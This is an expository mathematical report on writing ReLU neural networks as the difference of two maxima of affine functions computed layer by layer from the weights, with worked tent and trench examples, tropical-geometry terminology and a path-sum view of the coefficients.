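# Writing a ReLU network as maxima of affine functions computed from its weights

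## What is a max-affine function, and what does a ReLU network compute?

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network made of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of the function the network computes consists of finitely many flat parts that meet without gaps. Every such function equals the largest of one finite list of affine functions (weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant) minus the largest of another. For a ReLU network, an explicit formula gives both lists from the weights. The formula matches the network at every input, but the lists grow very fast as layers are added.

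### From units to a piecewise-linear function

An affine function has the form a·x + b, where the input x is a list of n numbers, a is the slope vector, and b is a constant. Its graph is a straight line when n = 1 and a flat plane when n = 2. Much of the literature says "linear" where "affine" would be correct, as in "piecewise linear".

ReLU is short for rectified linear unit, the function that turns a number z into max(0, z). A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant known as the bias, and applies ReLU. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer usually does the affine step alone. In the notation of Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, a network with d hidden layers computes

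f = T₍d+1₎ ∘ σ ∘ T₍d₎ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T₍1₎,

where each T is an affine map x ↦ Ax + b and σ applies ReLU to every coordinate. The matrices A hold the weights and the vectors b hold the biases. The architecture is the number of layers and the number of units in each, without the values of the weights.

A network with one input, three hidden units and one output is enough to see what happens. Give the hidden units weight 1 and biases 0, −1 and −2, and give the output weights 1, −2 and 1:

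t(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

For x below 0, all three units are off and t(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the unit with bias 0 is on, so t(x) = x. Between 1 and 2, the unit with bias −1 is also on, so t(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. Above 2, all three units are on and t(x) = x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 2) = 0. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2.

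The same holds for any number of inputs and hidden layers. The output is continuous because sums and compositions of continuous functions are continuous. The activation pattern at an input records which units are on and which are off. While the pattern stays fixed, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so the network is a composition of affine maps and is therefore affine. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy a finite list of affine inequalities, one per unit, so they form a polyhedron, possibly without some of its faces. With s hidden units there are at most 2ˢ patterns. A ReLU network therefore computes a piecewise-linear function, meaning a continuous function that is affine on each of finitely many polyhedra covering the input space.

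Conversely, Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that every piecewise-linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar, 2024) uses this result to treat the functions of ReLU networks and the piecewise-linear functions as the same class, which they are as long as the architecture is free to vary.

### One maximum gives exactly the convex functions

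A max-affine function is the largest of finitely many affine functions at each point:

F(x) = max(a₁·x + b₁, …, aₖ·x + bₖ).

Each affine function inside the maximum is a term, and the set of labels 1, …, k is the index set.

The graph of max(0, x, 2x − 2) follows whichever of three lines is highest at each x. The lines are the horizontal axis, the diagonal y = x, and the steeper line y = 2x − 2, which meets the diagonal at (2, 2). The graph is flat up to x = 0, follows the diagonal from 0 to 2, and then follows the steeper line. Its slopes increase from 0 to 1 to 2, so it bends upward at both corners.

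Every max-affine function bends upward like this. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. *Mathematics for Machine Learning and Data Science* (2023) has a short proof that the maximum of convex functions is convex, and for affine terms it goes as follows. Take inputs x and y and a number λ between 0 and 1. Each term ℓ satisfies

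ℓ(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λℓ(x) + (1 − λ)ℓ(y) ≤ λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on which term was chosen, so it also bounds the largest one, F(λx + (1 − λ)y).

Conversely, every convex piecewise-linear function f is a single maximum of affine functions, though this is less obvious. The terms are the affine functions that f equals on its polyhedra. Let ℓ be one of them, let p be a point inside its polyhedron, and let x be any other input. For a small enough λ > 0, the point q = (1 − λ)p + λx is still in the polyhedron, so f(q) = ℓ(q). Convexity then gives ℓ(q) ≤ (1 − λ)ℓ(p) + λf(x). Since ℓ is affine, ℓ(q) also equals (1 − λ)ℓ(p) + λℓ(x), so ℓ(x) ≤ f(x). Therefore none of these affine functions exceeds f anywhere, and at each input one of them equals f, so f is their maximum.

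The tent is not convex. It is 0 at x = 0 and x = 2, so if it were convex, it would be at most 0 at the midpoint x = 1, but its value there is 1. Every maximum of affine functions is convex, so the tent is not the maximum of any list of affine functions.

Convexity can also be checked locally. In one variable, a piecewise-linear function is convex exactly when its slope never drops. The tent's slopes are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so they change by +1, −2 and +1, and the −2 at the peak rules out a single maximum. *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich, 2024) proves a version of this test for any number of inputs. The function is convex if and only if e·(a_P − a_Q) ≥ 0 at every wall shared by two polyhedra P and Q, where e is the unit vector perpendicular to the wall and pointing into P, and a_P and a_Q are the function's slope vectors on P and Q. Corners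 where several walls meet need no separate check, because a line segment that passes through a corner can be shifted slightly to miss it.

### Why a difference of two is enough

The tent has a downward fold, but subtraction can produce one. Sort the hidden units of the tent network by the sign of their output weights. The two with positive weight add up to

max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2) = max(0, x, x − 2, 2x − 2) = max(0, x, 2x − 2),

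where the term x − 2 drops out because it always lies below x. The unit with weight −2 contributes 2·max(0, x − 1) = max(0, 2x − 2). So

t(x) = max(0, x, 2x − 2) − max(0, 2x − 2).

At x = 1.5 this gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the correct value. The max-affine function from the previous drawing produces the tent's two upward folds, and the subtracted one produces the downward fold.

In one variable the same sorting handles any piecewise-linear function: put the upward folds into F, the downward folds into G, and any leftover affine function into F. With more inputs the folds meet in complicated ways and sorting them is no longer so simple, but the conclusion survives. One proof starts from a theorem in Ovchinnikov (2002), *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, which implies that every piecewise-linear function is a minimum of finitely many max-affine functions. *The basic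 tropical polynomials generate the semifield of r-symmetric tropical rational functions* (2026) takes this route. The minimum then goes away through the identity

min(A, B) = A + B − max(A, B).

If A and B are max-affine, so are A + B (add each term of A to each term of B) and max(A, B) (merge the two lists of terms). The identity extends to minima of more than two terms. A function written as F − G, with F and G both max-affine, is in difference form, and every piecewise-linear function can be written this way.

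A function written as a difference F − G of max-affine functions has infinitely many such forms, since adding the same max-affine function to both F and G leaves their difference unchanged and keeps both convex. For a ReLU network, a recursion through the layers computes one of these forms directly from the weights, without first finding the polyhedra on which the network is affine.

### Terms, pieces and linear regions

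A term is an affine function inside a maximum, so it is part of a formula. A piece is an affine function that the network actually computes on some full-dimensional part of the input space. A linear region is a largest connected full-dimensional set of inputs on which the network is affine.

Some terms of a maximum may not be pieces of the function. *Locally Near Optimal Piecewise Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2026) gives the example max(−x, x, x/2), which equals max(−x, x). The term x/2 is not a piece because it reaches the maximum only at 0. When a function is written as a difference of two maxima, some of its pieces may not appear as terms in either one. The tent's descending piece, 2 − x, is the term x from F minus the term 2x − 2 from G. One piece can also cover several linear regions. The tent has three pieces (0, x and 2 − x) but four linear regions, because the piece 0 covers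 a region on each side.

Counting activation patterns gives another number. Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Its six units have 64 possible on/off combinations, but only seven occur. Two of these hold only along a ray. The other five cover full-dimensional sets of inputs, but the network computes the same function, −y, on three of them, so there are only three pieces and three linear regions. The region for −y is not convex, so if regions must be convex, it has to be split in two, which makes four.

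Papers use "number of linear regions" for all of these counts. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use and traced small errors in earlier papers to the confusion. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, defines a region by its set of active units because this makes regions easier to analyse, but acknowledges that two neighbouring regions may then have the same affine function. If regions must be connected, the count can also depend on whether they are open or closed sets. The function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants form one region if regions are closed and two if they are open. Open sets are the better choice for networks, since an open region always consists of whole full-dimensional activation regions, apart from boundary points, while a closed one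 sometimes does not.

Two more terms in the sources can be confusing. Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich count each polyhedron as a "piece", and *On the space of coefficients of a Feed Forward Neural Network* (Valluri and Campbell, 2021) often uses "piece-wise linear" for what this report calls a max-affine function.

### The tropical vocabulary

Much of the work on difference forms uses the language of tropical geometry, a branch of algebraic geometry in which the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. The distributive law still holds, since a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c).

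| Tropical expression | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|
| sum, a ⊕ b | max(a, b) |
| product, a ⊙ b | a + b |
| quotient, a ⊘ b | a − b |
| power, x to the a | a times x |
| monomial | affine function whose slopes are whole numbers, 0 or more |
| polynomial | maximum of finitely many monomials |
| signomial | max-affine function, with any real slopes |
| rational function | one polynomial minus another |
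| rational signomial | difference form, with any real slopes |

In this notation max(0, x, 2x − 2) becomes 0 ⊕ x ⊕ (−2) ⊙ x², a quadratic polynomial, and the tent is that polynomial divided by 0 ⊕ (−2) ⊙ x². Some authors, including Speyer and Sturmfels in *Tropical Mathematics*, use the minimum instead of the maximum, which makes their tropical polynomials concave. *Combinatorics and Genus of Tropical Intersections and Ehrhart Theory* (2009) points out that results are easy to translate between the two conventions.

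The exact formula does not require whole-number slopes. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, assume integer weights because weights become exponents. They justify the assumption by approximating real weights with fractions and then clearing denominators, arguing that scaling all weights and biases by the same positive constant makes no difference. That is not quite right for a deep network, where multiplying every weight by c rescales the output only if the biases in layer k are multiplied by cᵏ. However, the same paper also proves that every ReLU network with real weights is a tropical rational signomial, and Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar use the integer and real versions of the terms interchangeably. The approach also covers other piecewise-linear activations, such as leaky ReLU and the absolute value, but not smooth ones like the sigmoid or the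 hyperbolic tangent.

### Where the idea comes from

Difference forms are older than deep learning. Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich call their existence a folklore fact and trace explicit constructions back to Bittner, who treated functions of one variable in 1970. Melzer treated functions of several variables that scale with their input in 1986, and Kripfganz and Schulze published another construction in 1987. Other researchers built functions directly from maxima. Breiman's hinging hyperplanes of 1993 are sums of maxima of two affine functions, each with a plus or minus sign, and *A Note on the Representation Power of GHHs* (2021) observes that they amount to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Wang and Sun later allowed up to n + 1 affine functions in each maximum, where n is the number of inputs. These sums can represent every piecewise-linear function, according to *Stable Parametrization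 of Continuous and Piecewise-Linear Functions* (2022). Grouping the terms with plus signs separately from those with minus signs turns such a sum into a difference form.

Two papers from May 2018 connected ReLU networks with tropical geometry. Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018), in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*, treated single layers as tropical polynomials and used them to bound the number of linear regions. Their bound for one input and three units is four regions, which the tent attains. Zhang and colleagues treated whole networks, and the formula for F and G comes from their layer-by-layer recursion.

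Valluri and Campbell wanted to describe all the weights that give one and the same function, and for that they needed to know what the recursion produces. Their answer takes up a single remark. The coefficients of the affine terms are polynomial expressions in the entries of W₊ and W₋, the positive and negative parts of the weight matrices, and the index sets of the two maxima depend only on the architecture. (The constants in the terms also involve the biases, which the remark leaves out.)

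A single output weight v on a single unit shows what this means. Write v⁺ = max(v, 0) and v⁻ = max(−v, 0), so that v = v⁺ − v⁻. Then

v·max(0, x) = max(0, v⁺x) − max(0, v⁻x).

Each maximum has two terms, whatever v is. The slope v⁺ is trivially a polynomial in v⁺, but not in v, because it equals v when v is positive and 0 when v is negative. The coefficients are polynomials in the weights themselves only as long as no weight changes sign.

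## How are the two maxima worked out from the weights?

The identity v·max(0, x) = max(0, v⁺x) − max(0, v⁻x) writes one unit multiplied by one weight as a difference of two maxima. A whole network needs this step for every weight, layer by layer. Each unit's output is written as F − G, where F and G are max-affine functions. The next layer's weights combine these pairs into a new pair for each of its units. The pair at the last layer is the difference form of the network.

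### Three rules for maxima

The scaling rule says that a non-negative number passes inside a maximum. For w ≥ 0,

w·max(a, b) = max(wa, wb).

This works because multiplying two numbers by the same w ≥ 0 never reverses their order. Multiplying by a negative number does, so the maximum becomes a minimum. For example, −2·max(0, x − 1) = min(0, 2 − 2x), which bends downward at x = 1 and so is not the maximum of any list of affine functions. This reversal is the only obstacle in the derivation, and it is why the derivation separates the positive and negative parts of the weights.

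The sum rule turns a sum of maxima into one maximum, over all ways of taking one term from each:

max(p, q) + max(r, s) = max(p + r, q + r, p + s, q + s).

The two choices are independent, so the largest sum pairs the larger of p and q with the larger of r and s. The cross terms p + s and q + r are needed. For example, with p = 1, q = 0, r = 0 and s = 1, max(p, q) + max(r, s) = 2, which equals p + s, while p + r and q + s are both 1.

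The shift rule deals with ReLU itself:

max(H − G, 0) = max(H, G) − G.

The identity max(H − G, 0) = max(H, G) − G adds G to both entries of the maximum and subtracts it outside. If H = 3 and G = 5, the left side is max(−2, 0) = 0 and the right side is 5 − 5 = 0. The identity is useful because max(H, G) is max-affine when H and G are. Zimmermann and Loho (2026) start from it in *Hidden Monotonicity* when they split trained image classifiers into two convex parts.

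### One layer of the recursion

Suppose every unit j in some layer already has its output in the form Fⱼ − Gⱼ. A unit in the next layer has a weight wⱼ for each of them and a bias b. Before applying ReLU, it computes

Σ wⱼ(Fⱼ − Gⱼ) + b = Σ (wⱼ⁺ − wⱼ⁻)(Fⱼ − Gⱼ) + b.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products for each j, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. Collect the ones with a plus sign, together with the bias, in H, and the ones with a minus sign in G′:

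H = Σ (wⱼ⁺Fⱼ + wⱼ⁻Gⱼ) + b,

G′ = Σ (wⱼ⁻Fⱼ + wⱼ⁺Gⱼ).

The weighted sum is now H − G′. Every number that multiplies an F or a G is non-negative, so the scaling and sum rules turn H into one maximum and G′ into another. ReLU then gives max(H − G′, 0), which the shift rule rewrites as max(H, G′) − G′. For a whole layer, with the weights in a matrix W = W⁺ − W⁻ split entry by entry, the recursion is

H = W⁺F + W⁻G + b,

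G′ = W⁻F + W⁺G,

F′ = max(H, G′).

A positive weight sends F to the positive side and G to the negative side. A negative weight swaps them, since subtracting F − G is the same as adding G − F. If the last layer has no ReLU, its pair is H and G′.

Brandenburg and colleagues, in their paper on real tropical geometry, write out what this does to single terms. To make a term of H, choose one term sⱼ·x + aⱼ from each Fⱼ and one term tⱼ·x + cⱼ from each Gⱼ. The new term then has

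slope Σ (wⱼ⁺sⱼ + wⱼ⁻tⱼ) and constant Σ (wⱼ⁺aⱼ + wⱼ⁻cⱼ) + b.

Every combination of choices gives one term of H. Exchanging wⱼ⁺ and wⱼ⁻ and leaving out b gives the terms of G′. These rules and a starting point are enough to compute all the coefficients of a network of any depth. The simplest starting point is the first hidden layer, where max(Wx + b, 0) is already a maximum of affine functions, so F = max(Wx + b, 0) and G = 0.

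Zhang and colleagues state the recursion as a proposition for integer weights, and Valluri and Campbell prove it by induction for real ones. Slightly before both, an appendix to *Trusting SVM for Piecewise Linear CNNs* (2016), a paper on training image classifiers one layer at a time, gave the same formulas for F, G and ReLU without tropical vocabulary. *Piecewise Linear Regression via a Difference of Convex Functions* (2020) also has a proof by induction over the layers, but a misprint in its sum rule adds the two entries of the first maximum instead of the first entries of both maxima.

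### The tent network in full

The tent needed three hidden units when the output layer was affine. With a ReLU at the output, two are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), t = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂).

For x ≤ 1, only h₁ can be positive, so t = ReLU(x). For x > 1, h₁ − 2h₂ = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, and the output ReLU makes t zero from x = 2 onwards.

The hidden layer gives F₁ = max(x, 0) and F₂ = max(x − 1, 0), with G₁ = G₂ = 0. The output weights are 1 and −2. Their positive parts are 1 and 0, and their negative parts are 0 and 2, so

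H = 1·F₁ + 0·F₂,

G = 0·F₁ + 2·F₂.

Each of F₁ and F₂ has two terms, which makes four combinations.

| Term from F₁ | Term from F₂ | Term of H | Term of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | x | 0 |
| 0 | x − 1 | 0 | 2x − 2 |
| x | x − 1 | x | 2x − 2 |

The list for G has four terms, and the list for F = max(H, G) has eight: the four of H and the four of G. Most of them are duplicates. Merging these leaves

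t(x) = max(0, x, 2x − 2) − max(0, 2x − 2).

At x = 1.5, F is the largest of 0, 1.5 and 1, and G is the larger of 0 and 1, so F − G = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The network gives the same output, since h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 0.5 and ReLU(1.5 − 1) = 0.5. At x = 3, F and G both equal 4, so F − G = 0, and the network also outputs ReLU(3 − 4) = 0.

The linear regions can also be read off. F has folds at x = 0, where x overtakes 0, and at x = 2, where 2x − 2 overtakes x. G has one fold, at x = 1. Between neighbouring folds, both are affine:

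| Inputs | F | G | F − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x |
| 1 to 2 | x | 2x − 2 | 2 − x |
| x above 2 | 2x − 2 | 2x − 2 | 0 |

These are the tent's four regions. In a larger network, some folds of F and G cancel, so neighbouring intervals or polyhedra may have to be joined to form the linear regions.

The three-unit network with an affine output gave the same two maxima, but only by coincidence, because the recursion's result depends on the network and not only on the function it computes. For instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, but the recursion gives max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and both maxima have a fold at x = 0.

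### The same network with letters

Replacing the numbers by letters shows where each term comes from. Let the two hidden units receive the weighted sums

ℓ₁ = u₁·x + c₁ and ℓ₂ = u₂·x + c₂,

and let the output unit have weights v₁ and v₂ and bias b. Then

H = max(b, v₁⁺ℓ₁ + b, v₂⁺ℓ₂ + b, v₁⁺ℓ₁ + v₂⁺ℓ₂ + b),

G = max(0, v₁⁻ℓ₁, v₂⁻ℓ₂, v₁⁻ℓ₁ + v₂⁻ℓ₂),

and F is again max(H, G). There is one term in H and one in G for every subset S of the hidden units, including the empty subset. The term of H for S is the sum of vᵢ⁺ℓᵢ over the units i in S, plus b. The term of G is the sum of vᵢ⁻ℓᵢ over the same units. This holds for any number of inputs and any number of hidden units, so with m hidden units F has 2·2ᵐ terms and G has 2ᵐ.

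The slope of a term of H is the sum of vᵢ⁺uᵢ over S, and its constant is b plus the sum of vᵢ⁺cᵢ over S. Changing the weights changes the values of the letters, but the eight positions in F and the four in G stay the same, and so do the letters in them. For example, if v₂ in the tent network changes from −2 to 2, then v₂⁺ is 2 and v₂⁻ is 0, so the four terms of H are 0, x, 2x − 2 and 3x − 2, and all four terms of G are 0. The function is then max(0, x, 3x − 2), which is convex.

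At a given input, the set of hidden units that are on gives the largest sum for H, because vᵢ⁺ℓᵢ raises the sum when ℓᵢ is positive and lowers it when ℓᵢ is negative (or leaves it unchanged if vᵢ⁺ is 0). The same subset gives the largest sum for G. F then takes the larger of H and G, which is H when the output unit is on and G when it is off. In the tent network at x = 1.5, both hidden units are on, which gives 1.5 for H and 1 for G, so the output unit is on. At x = 3, the same subset gives 3 for H and 4 for G, so the output unit is off, F equals G, and F − G is zero.

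The formula therefore includes a term for every conceivable activation pattern, whether or not any input produces it, and taking the maximum selects the right one. *Trusting SVM for Piecewise Linear CNNs* relies on this correspondence in its training method, which has to maximise over all conceivable patterns of the later layers. There are too many to try one by one, but an ordinary forward pass through two linked networks, one for each convex part, finds the maximum.

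### The first layer, thresholds and real weights

There are two ways to treat the first layer. Starting from F = max(Wx + b, 0) and G = 0 leaves its weights unsplit. Alternatively, the recursion can start at the input itself, with F = x and G = 0, and then it splits the first weight matrix as well:

F = max(W⁺x + b, W⁻x), G = W⁻x.

For the unit ReLU(1 − x), the unsplit version is max(1 − x, 0) − 0 and the split version is max(1, x) − x. Splitting adds the same linear function, here x, to both parts, so their difference does not change. For a network with one hidden layer and an output unit, splitting adds the sum of |vᵢ|uᵢ⁻·x over all hidden units to every term of F and G, where uᵢ⁻ contains the negative parts of the weights into unit i. This sum cancels in F − G.

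Zhang and colleagues split the first layer anyway, because a tropical polynomial may not have a negative slope such as the −1 in 1 − x. Their supplement has an example with two inputs, five hidden units and a ReLU output. The hidden units receive

−x₁ + x₂ + 1, x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, x₁ + 2x₂ + 2, −4x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2,

and the output weights are 1, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The recursion gives

H = F₁ + 2F₂ + F₃ + G₄ + 3G₅,

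G′ = F₄ + 3F₅ + G₁ + 2G₂ + G₃.

At the input (0, 1), the five F's are 2, 3, 4, 1 and 0, and the only nonzero G is G₂ = 3x₂ = 3. So H = 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 and G′ = 1 + 6 = 7, and the output is 12 − 7 = 5. Running the network directly gives hidden outputs of 2, 0, 4, 1 and 0, and the same final output, 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The example in the supplement swaps the two sums when it builds the corresponding polytopes. Swapping them here would give H = 7, G′ = 12 and an output of 0.

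Both Zhang and colleagues and Valluri and Campbell allow a more general unit, which outputs max(z, τ) for some threshold τ instead of max(z, 0). The shift rule needs only one change:

max(H − G′, τ) = max(H, G′ + τ) − G′.

Setting τ = 0 gives ReLU. Setting τ = −∞ removes every term of G′ + τ from the maximum, leaving H − G′, the output of a layer without ReLU. So one formula covers both hidden layers and an affine last layer. Finite thresholds other than zero give no new functions, because max(z, τ) = max(z − τ, 0) + τ, and biases can absorb both shifts.

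None of the recursion's rules requires the integer weights that Zhang and colleagues assume, and their own proof for real weights uses the same steps. The scaling rule, for example, holds for w = 0.7 or w = √2 just as it does for w = 2. If the tent's second output weight were −√2 instead of −2, the recursion would give G = max(0, √2x − √2), without rounding or clearing denominators.

### A deeper network, and a check without lists

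In the tent network the hidden units had G = 0, so half of the recursion was idle. One more layer puts it to use. Let a further unit take the tent as its input, with weight −2 and bias 1:

s(x) = ReLU(1 − 2t(x)).

The graph of s is a trench. It is at height 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.5, stays there until x = 1.5, and is back at height 1 from x = 2 onwards. Since the weight is negative, the tent's F and G swap sides:

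H = 2G + 1 = max(1, 4x − 3),

G′ = 2F = max(0, 2x, 4x − 4).

F′ is the maximum of all five of these terms. Two of them never matter, because 0 is always below 1 and 4x − 4 is always below 4x − 3. This leaves

s(x) = max(1, 2x, 4x − 3) − max(0, 2x, 4x − 4).

At x = 1.75 it gives 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, which is right, since t(1.75) = 0.25 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without merging along the way, the lists for this small network would have had 64 terms for F′ and 32 for G′.

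Finding the values of F and G at one input does not require the lists at all. Write z for the outputs of a layer, so that F = z + G. Substituting this into the recursion for G′ gives

G′ = W⁻(z + G) + W⁺G = W⁻z + |W|G,

where |W| = W⁺ + W⁻ holds the absolute values of the weights. Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026), in *DCEmbed*, use this to express both convex parts through the network's own activations. If the first layer is unsplit, G starts at zero, so every later G is a sum of ReLU outputs from earlier layers with non-negative coefficients. For the tent, G = 2h₂ and F = t + 2h₂. For the trench, G′ = 2t + 4h₂ and F′ = s + 2t + 4h₂. At x = 1.5, t and h₂ are both 0.5 and s is 0, so F′ and G′ should both be 3, and the lists agree: max(1, 3, 3) = 3 and max(0, 3, 2) = 3.

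This is a convenient way to test a program that computes the terms. It is also the practical way to evaluate F and G for a network of realistic size, since one forward pass gives their values even when the lists of terms are too long to write down. Sreekumar and colleagues use it to keep optimisation problems small, describing both convex parts exactly with one continuous variable and two linear inequalities per hidden unit.

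The formula for G′ also explains a numerical difficulty. The network's signals are multiplied by W, whose positive and negative weights partly cancel, but G is multiplied by |W|, where nothing cancels. In a layer with 100 inputs and all weights equal to 0.1 or −0.1, each row of |W| adds up to 10. If the entries of G are all equal, one such layer multiplies them by 10, and ten layers multiply them by ten billion. The output is then a small difference between two huge numbers. Even the trench has this problem in a mild form, since its value of 1 at x = 100 is computed as 397 − 396.

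Zimmermann and Loho ran into this problem when they split the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18. If the values become too large, they shift F and G by the same constant. This changes neither the differences nor the slopes, because the same entry is still the largest in each maximum. They also compute in 64-bit arithmetic and can correct F − G against the stored activations of the original network. These steps would be unnecessary in exact arithmetic.

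### Other piecewise-linear units

ReLU enters the recursion only through the shift rule, so a different unit needs only a different version of that rule. Leaky ReLU outputs max(z, αz) for a fixed α between 0 and 1, so it lets a fraction of a negative input through. With z = H − G, adding G to both entries gives

max(H − G, α(H − G)) = max(H, αH + (1 − α)G) − G.

All the coefficients inside the maximum are non-negative, so the maximum expands into a list of affine terms. G is the same as for ReLU, and setting α = 0 gives ReLU. The absolute value works similarly: |H − G| = max(2H, 2G) − (H + G).

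A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Max pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest of a group of neighbouring units. Both have to take a maximum of several differences, say A₁ − B₁ up to A_K − B_K, and the parts to be subtracted are not the same. The remedy is to subtract all of them:

maxₖ (Aₖ − Bₖ) = maxₖ (Aₖ + the sum of the other B's) − (B₁ + … + B_K).

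For example, max(3 − 1, 5 − 4) = max(3 + 4, 5 + 1) − (1 + 4) = 7 − 5 = 2. In tropical notation, max is addition and subtraction is division, so this is the same as adding fractions with a common denominator. For a maxout unit, splitting the weights of each sum gives its Aₖ and Bₖ. For max pooling, Aₖ and Bₖ are the F and G of the k-th unit in the group. ReLU is the case K = 2 with A₂ = B₂ = 0.

*Trusting SVM for Piecewise Linear CNNs* uses this rule for max pooling, as do Zimmermann and Loho. Zimmermann and Loho also try a rule that takes less computation, which passes on only the A and B of the unit with the largest value in the pool. The difference A − B is still correct at every input, but A and B may no longer be convex, and so may no longer be maxima of affine functions.

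More generally, any activation that is itself a difference of two max-affine functions can go into the recursion. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, prove this, and their software converts such networks into difference forms. A unit that clips its input to the range from 0 to 1 is a simple case. It computes max(z, 0) − max(z − 1, 0), and applying the shift rule to each part gives

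max(H, G) − max(H − 1, G),

where the two subtracted G's have cancelled.

If the activation has negative slopes, they need splitting just as negative weights do. The general proof in the appendix to *Trusting SVM for Piecewise Linear CNNs* omits this step and treats any linear combination of maxima as a maximum, which is true only when the coefficients are non-negative. Splitting the coefficients into positive and negative parts fixes the proof.

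The other common parts of a network are affine, so the recursion covers them too. A convolution is a weight matrix with many repeated entries, so splitting its kernel splits the matrix. Average pooling has only non-negative weights, so it acts on F and G separately. A residual connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later one's, so it adds the two F's and the two G's. Zimmermann and Loho also split each bias between the two parts, which keeps all the parameters non-negative. The formula works without this split because adding a constant of either sign to a max-affine function leaves it max-affine.

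Batch normalisation rescales signals by their mean and standard deviation. After training these are fixed numbers, so the step is affine, but during training they depend on the current batch and the step is not even piecewise linear. Smooth activations such as ELU and Swish also fall outside the formula. Zimmermann and Loho replace them with small ReLU networks, so the two maxima are exact for the modified network but only approximate for the original.

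## Why are the coefficients polynomials, and why does the list of terms depend only on the architecture?

The recursion builds each new term from old ones only by multiplying and adding. A term of H is the sum of one term from each Fⱼ, multiplied by wⱼ⁺, one term from each Gⱼ, multiplied by wⱼ⁻, and the bias b. Taking a maximum collects terms into a list without changing them. Both halves of the remark by Valluri and Campbell follow from this. They leave the proof as a routine induction. It is short, but it proves slightly more than the remark states and shows where the exceptions are.

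### The induction over layers

At the input, F = x and G = 0. Every slope is a list of zeros and ones and every constant is 0, so the coefficients are trivially polynomials.

Now suppose that in some layer every slope is a polynomial in the entries of W⁺ and W⁻ with non-negative integer coefficients, and that every constant is such a polynomial with the biases as additional variables. The slope of a new term is a sum of these polynomials, each multiplied by wⱼ⁺ or wⱼ⁻, so it is also a polynomial with non-negative integer coefficients. The same is true of the constant, which is formed in the same way with b added. The terms of G′ are formed like this too, but with wⱼ⁺ and wⱼ⁻ exchanged and b left out. F′ consists of the terms of H and G′, unchanged. If the units have a nonzero threshold τ, then τ is added to the constants of the terms from G′ and becomes one more variable. This completes the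 induction.

The integer coefficients are never larger than 1. Within one new term, wⱼ⁺ multiplies only the slope taken from Fⱼ, and wⱼ⁻ multiplies only the slope taken from Gⱼ. Products that come from different Fⱼ or Gⱼ therefore contain different variables and cannot add up to a term with coefficient 2.

Zhang and colleagues get true tropical polynomials because the slopes are non-negative integers. The positive and negative parts of an integer weight are both non-negative integers, so adding and multiplying them gives slopes that are too.

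This depends on splitting the first layer. Valluri and Campbell start from max(Wx + b, τ), whose slopes are the unsplit first-layer weights. Each weight is w⁺ − w⁻, which is still a polynomial in the two parts but has a coefficient of −1. They mention only polynomial expressions, so their remark holds with or without the split.

### Slopes as sums over paths

Multiplying out the recursion turns each slope into a sum over paths. A path runs backwards from the output unit to one of the inputs, through one unit in each layer, and contributes the product of the weights along the way.

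To keep track of positive and negative parts, we give every unit two copies, one for F and one for G. A path stays in the same kind of copy when it crosses a positive part wⱼ⁺ and switches to the other kind when it crosses a negative part wⱼ⁻. At the input, the F copy is x and the G copy is 0, so only paths that end in an F copy contribute to the slope. *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games* (Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, 2025) doubles the units the same way and turns the network into a game that runs from the output back to the input. One player moves at the plus copies and tries to maximize the payoff, the other moves at the minus copies and tries to minimize it, and each may stop or continue. Under optimal play, the value of the game is the network's output.

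Their example has two inputs and two hidden units, which receive 7x₁ − 8x₂ + 42 and −x₁ − 2x₂ + 33. The output unit has weights 2 and −5 and bias 7. When all three units are on, these are the paths:

| Path back from the output | Weights | Product without signs | Switches | Contributes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1, then x₁ | 2, 7 | 14 | 0 | F |
| unit 2, then x₁ | −5, −1 | 5 | 2 | F |
| unit 1, then x₂ | 2, −8 | 16 | 1 | G |
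| unit 2, then x₂ | −5, −2 | 10 | 2 | F |

The last column follows from the copy in which each path starts. To end in an F copy, a path for F needs an even number of switches because it starts in the F copy of the output, while a path for G needs an odd number because it starts in the G copy. So the term of F has slopes 14 + 5 = 19 and 10, and the term of G has slopes 0 and 16.

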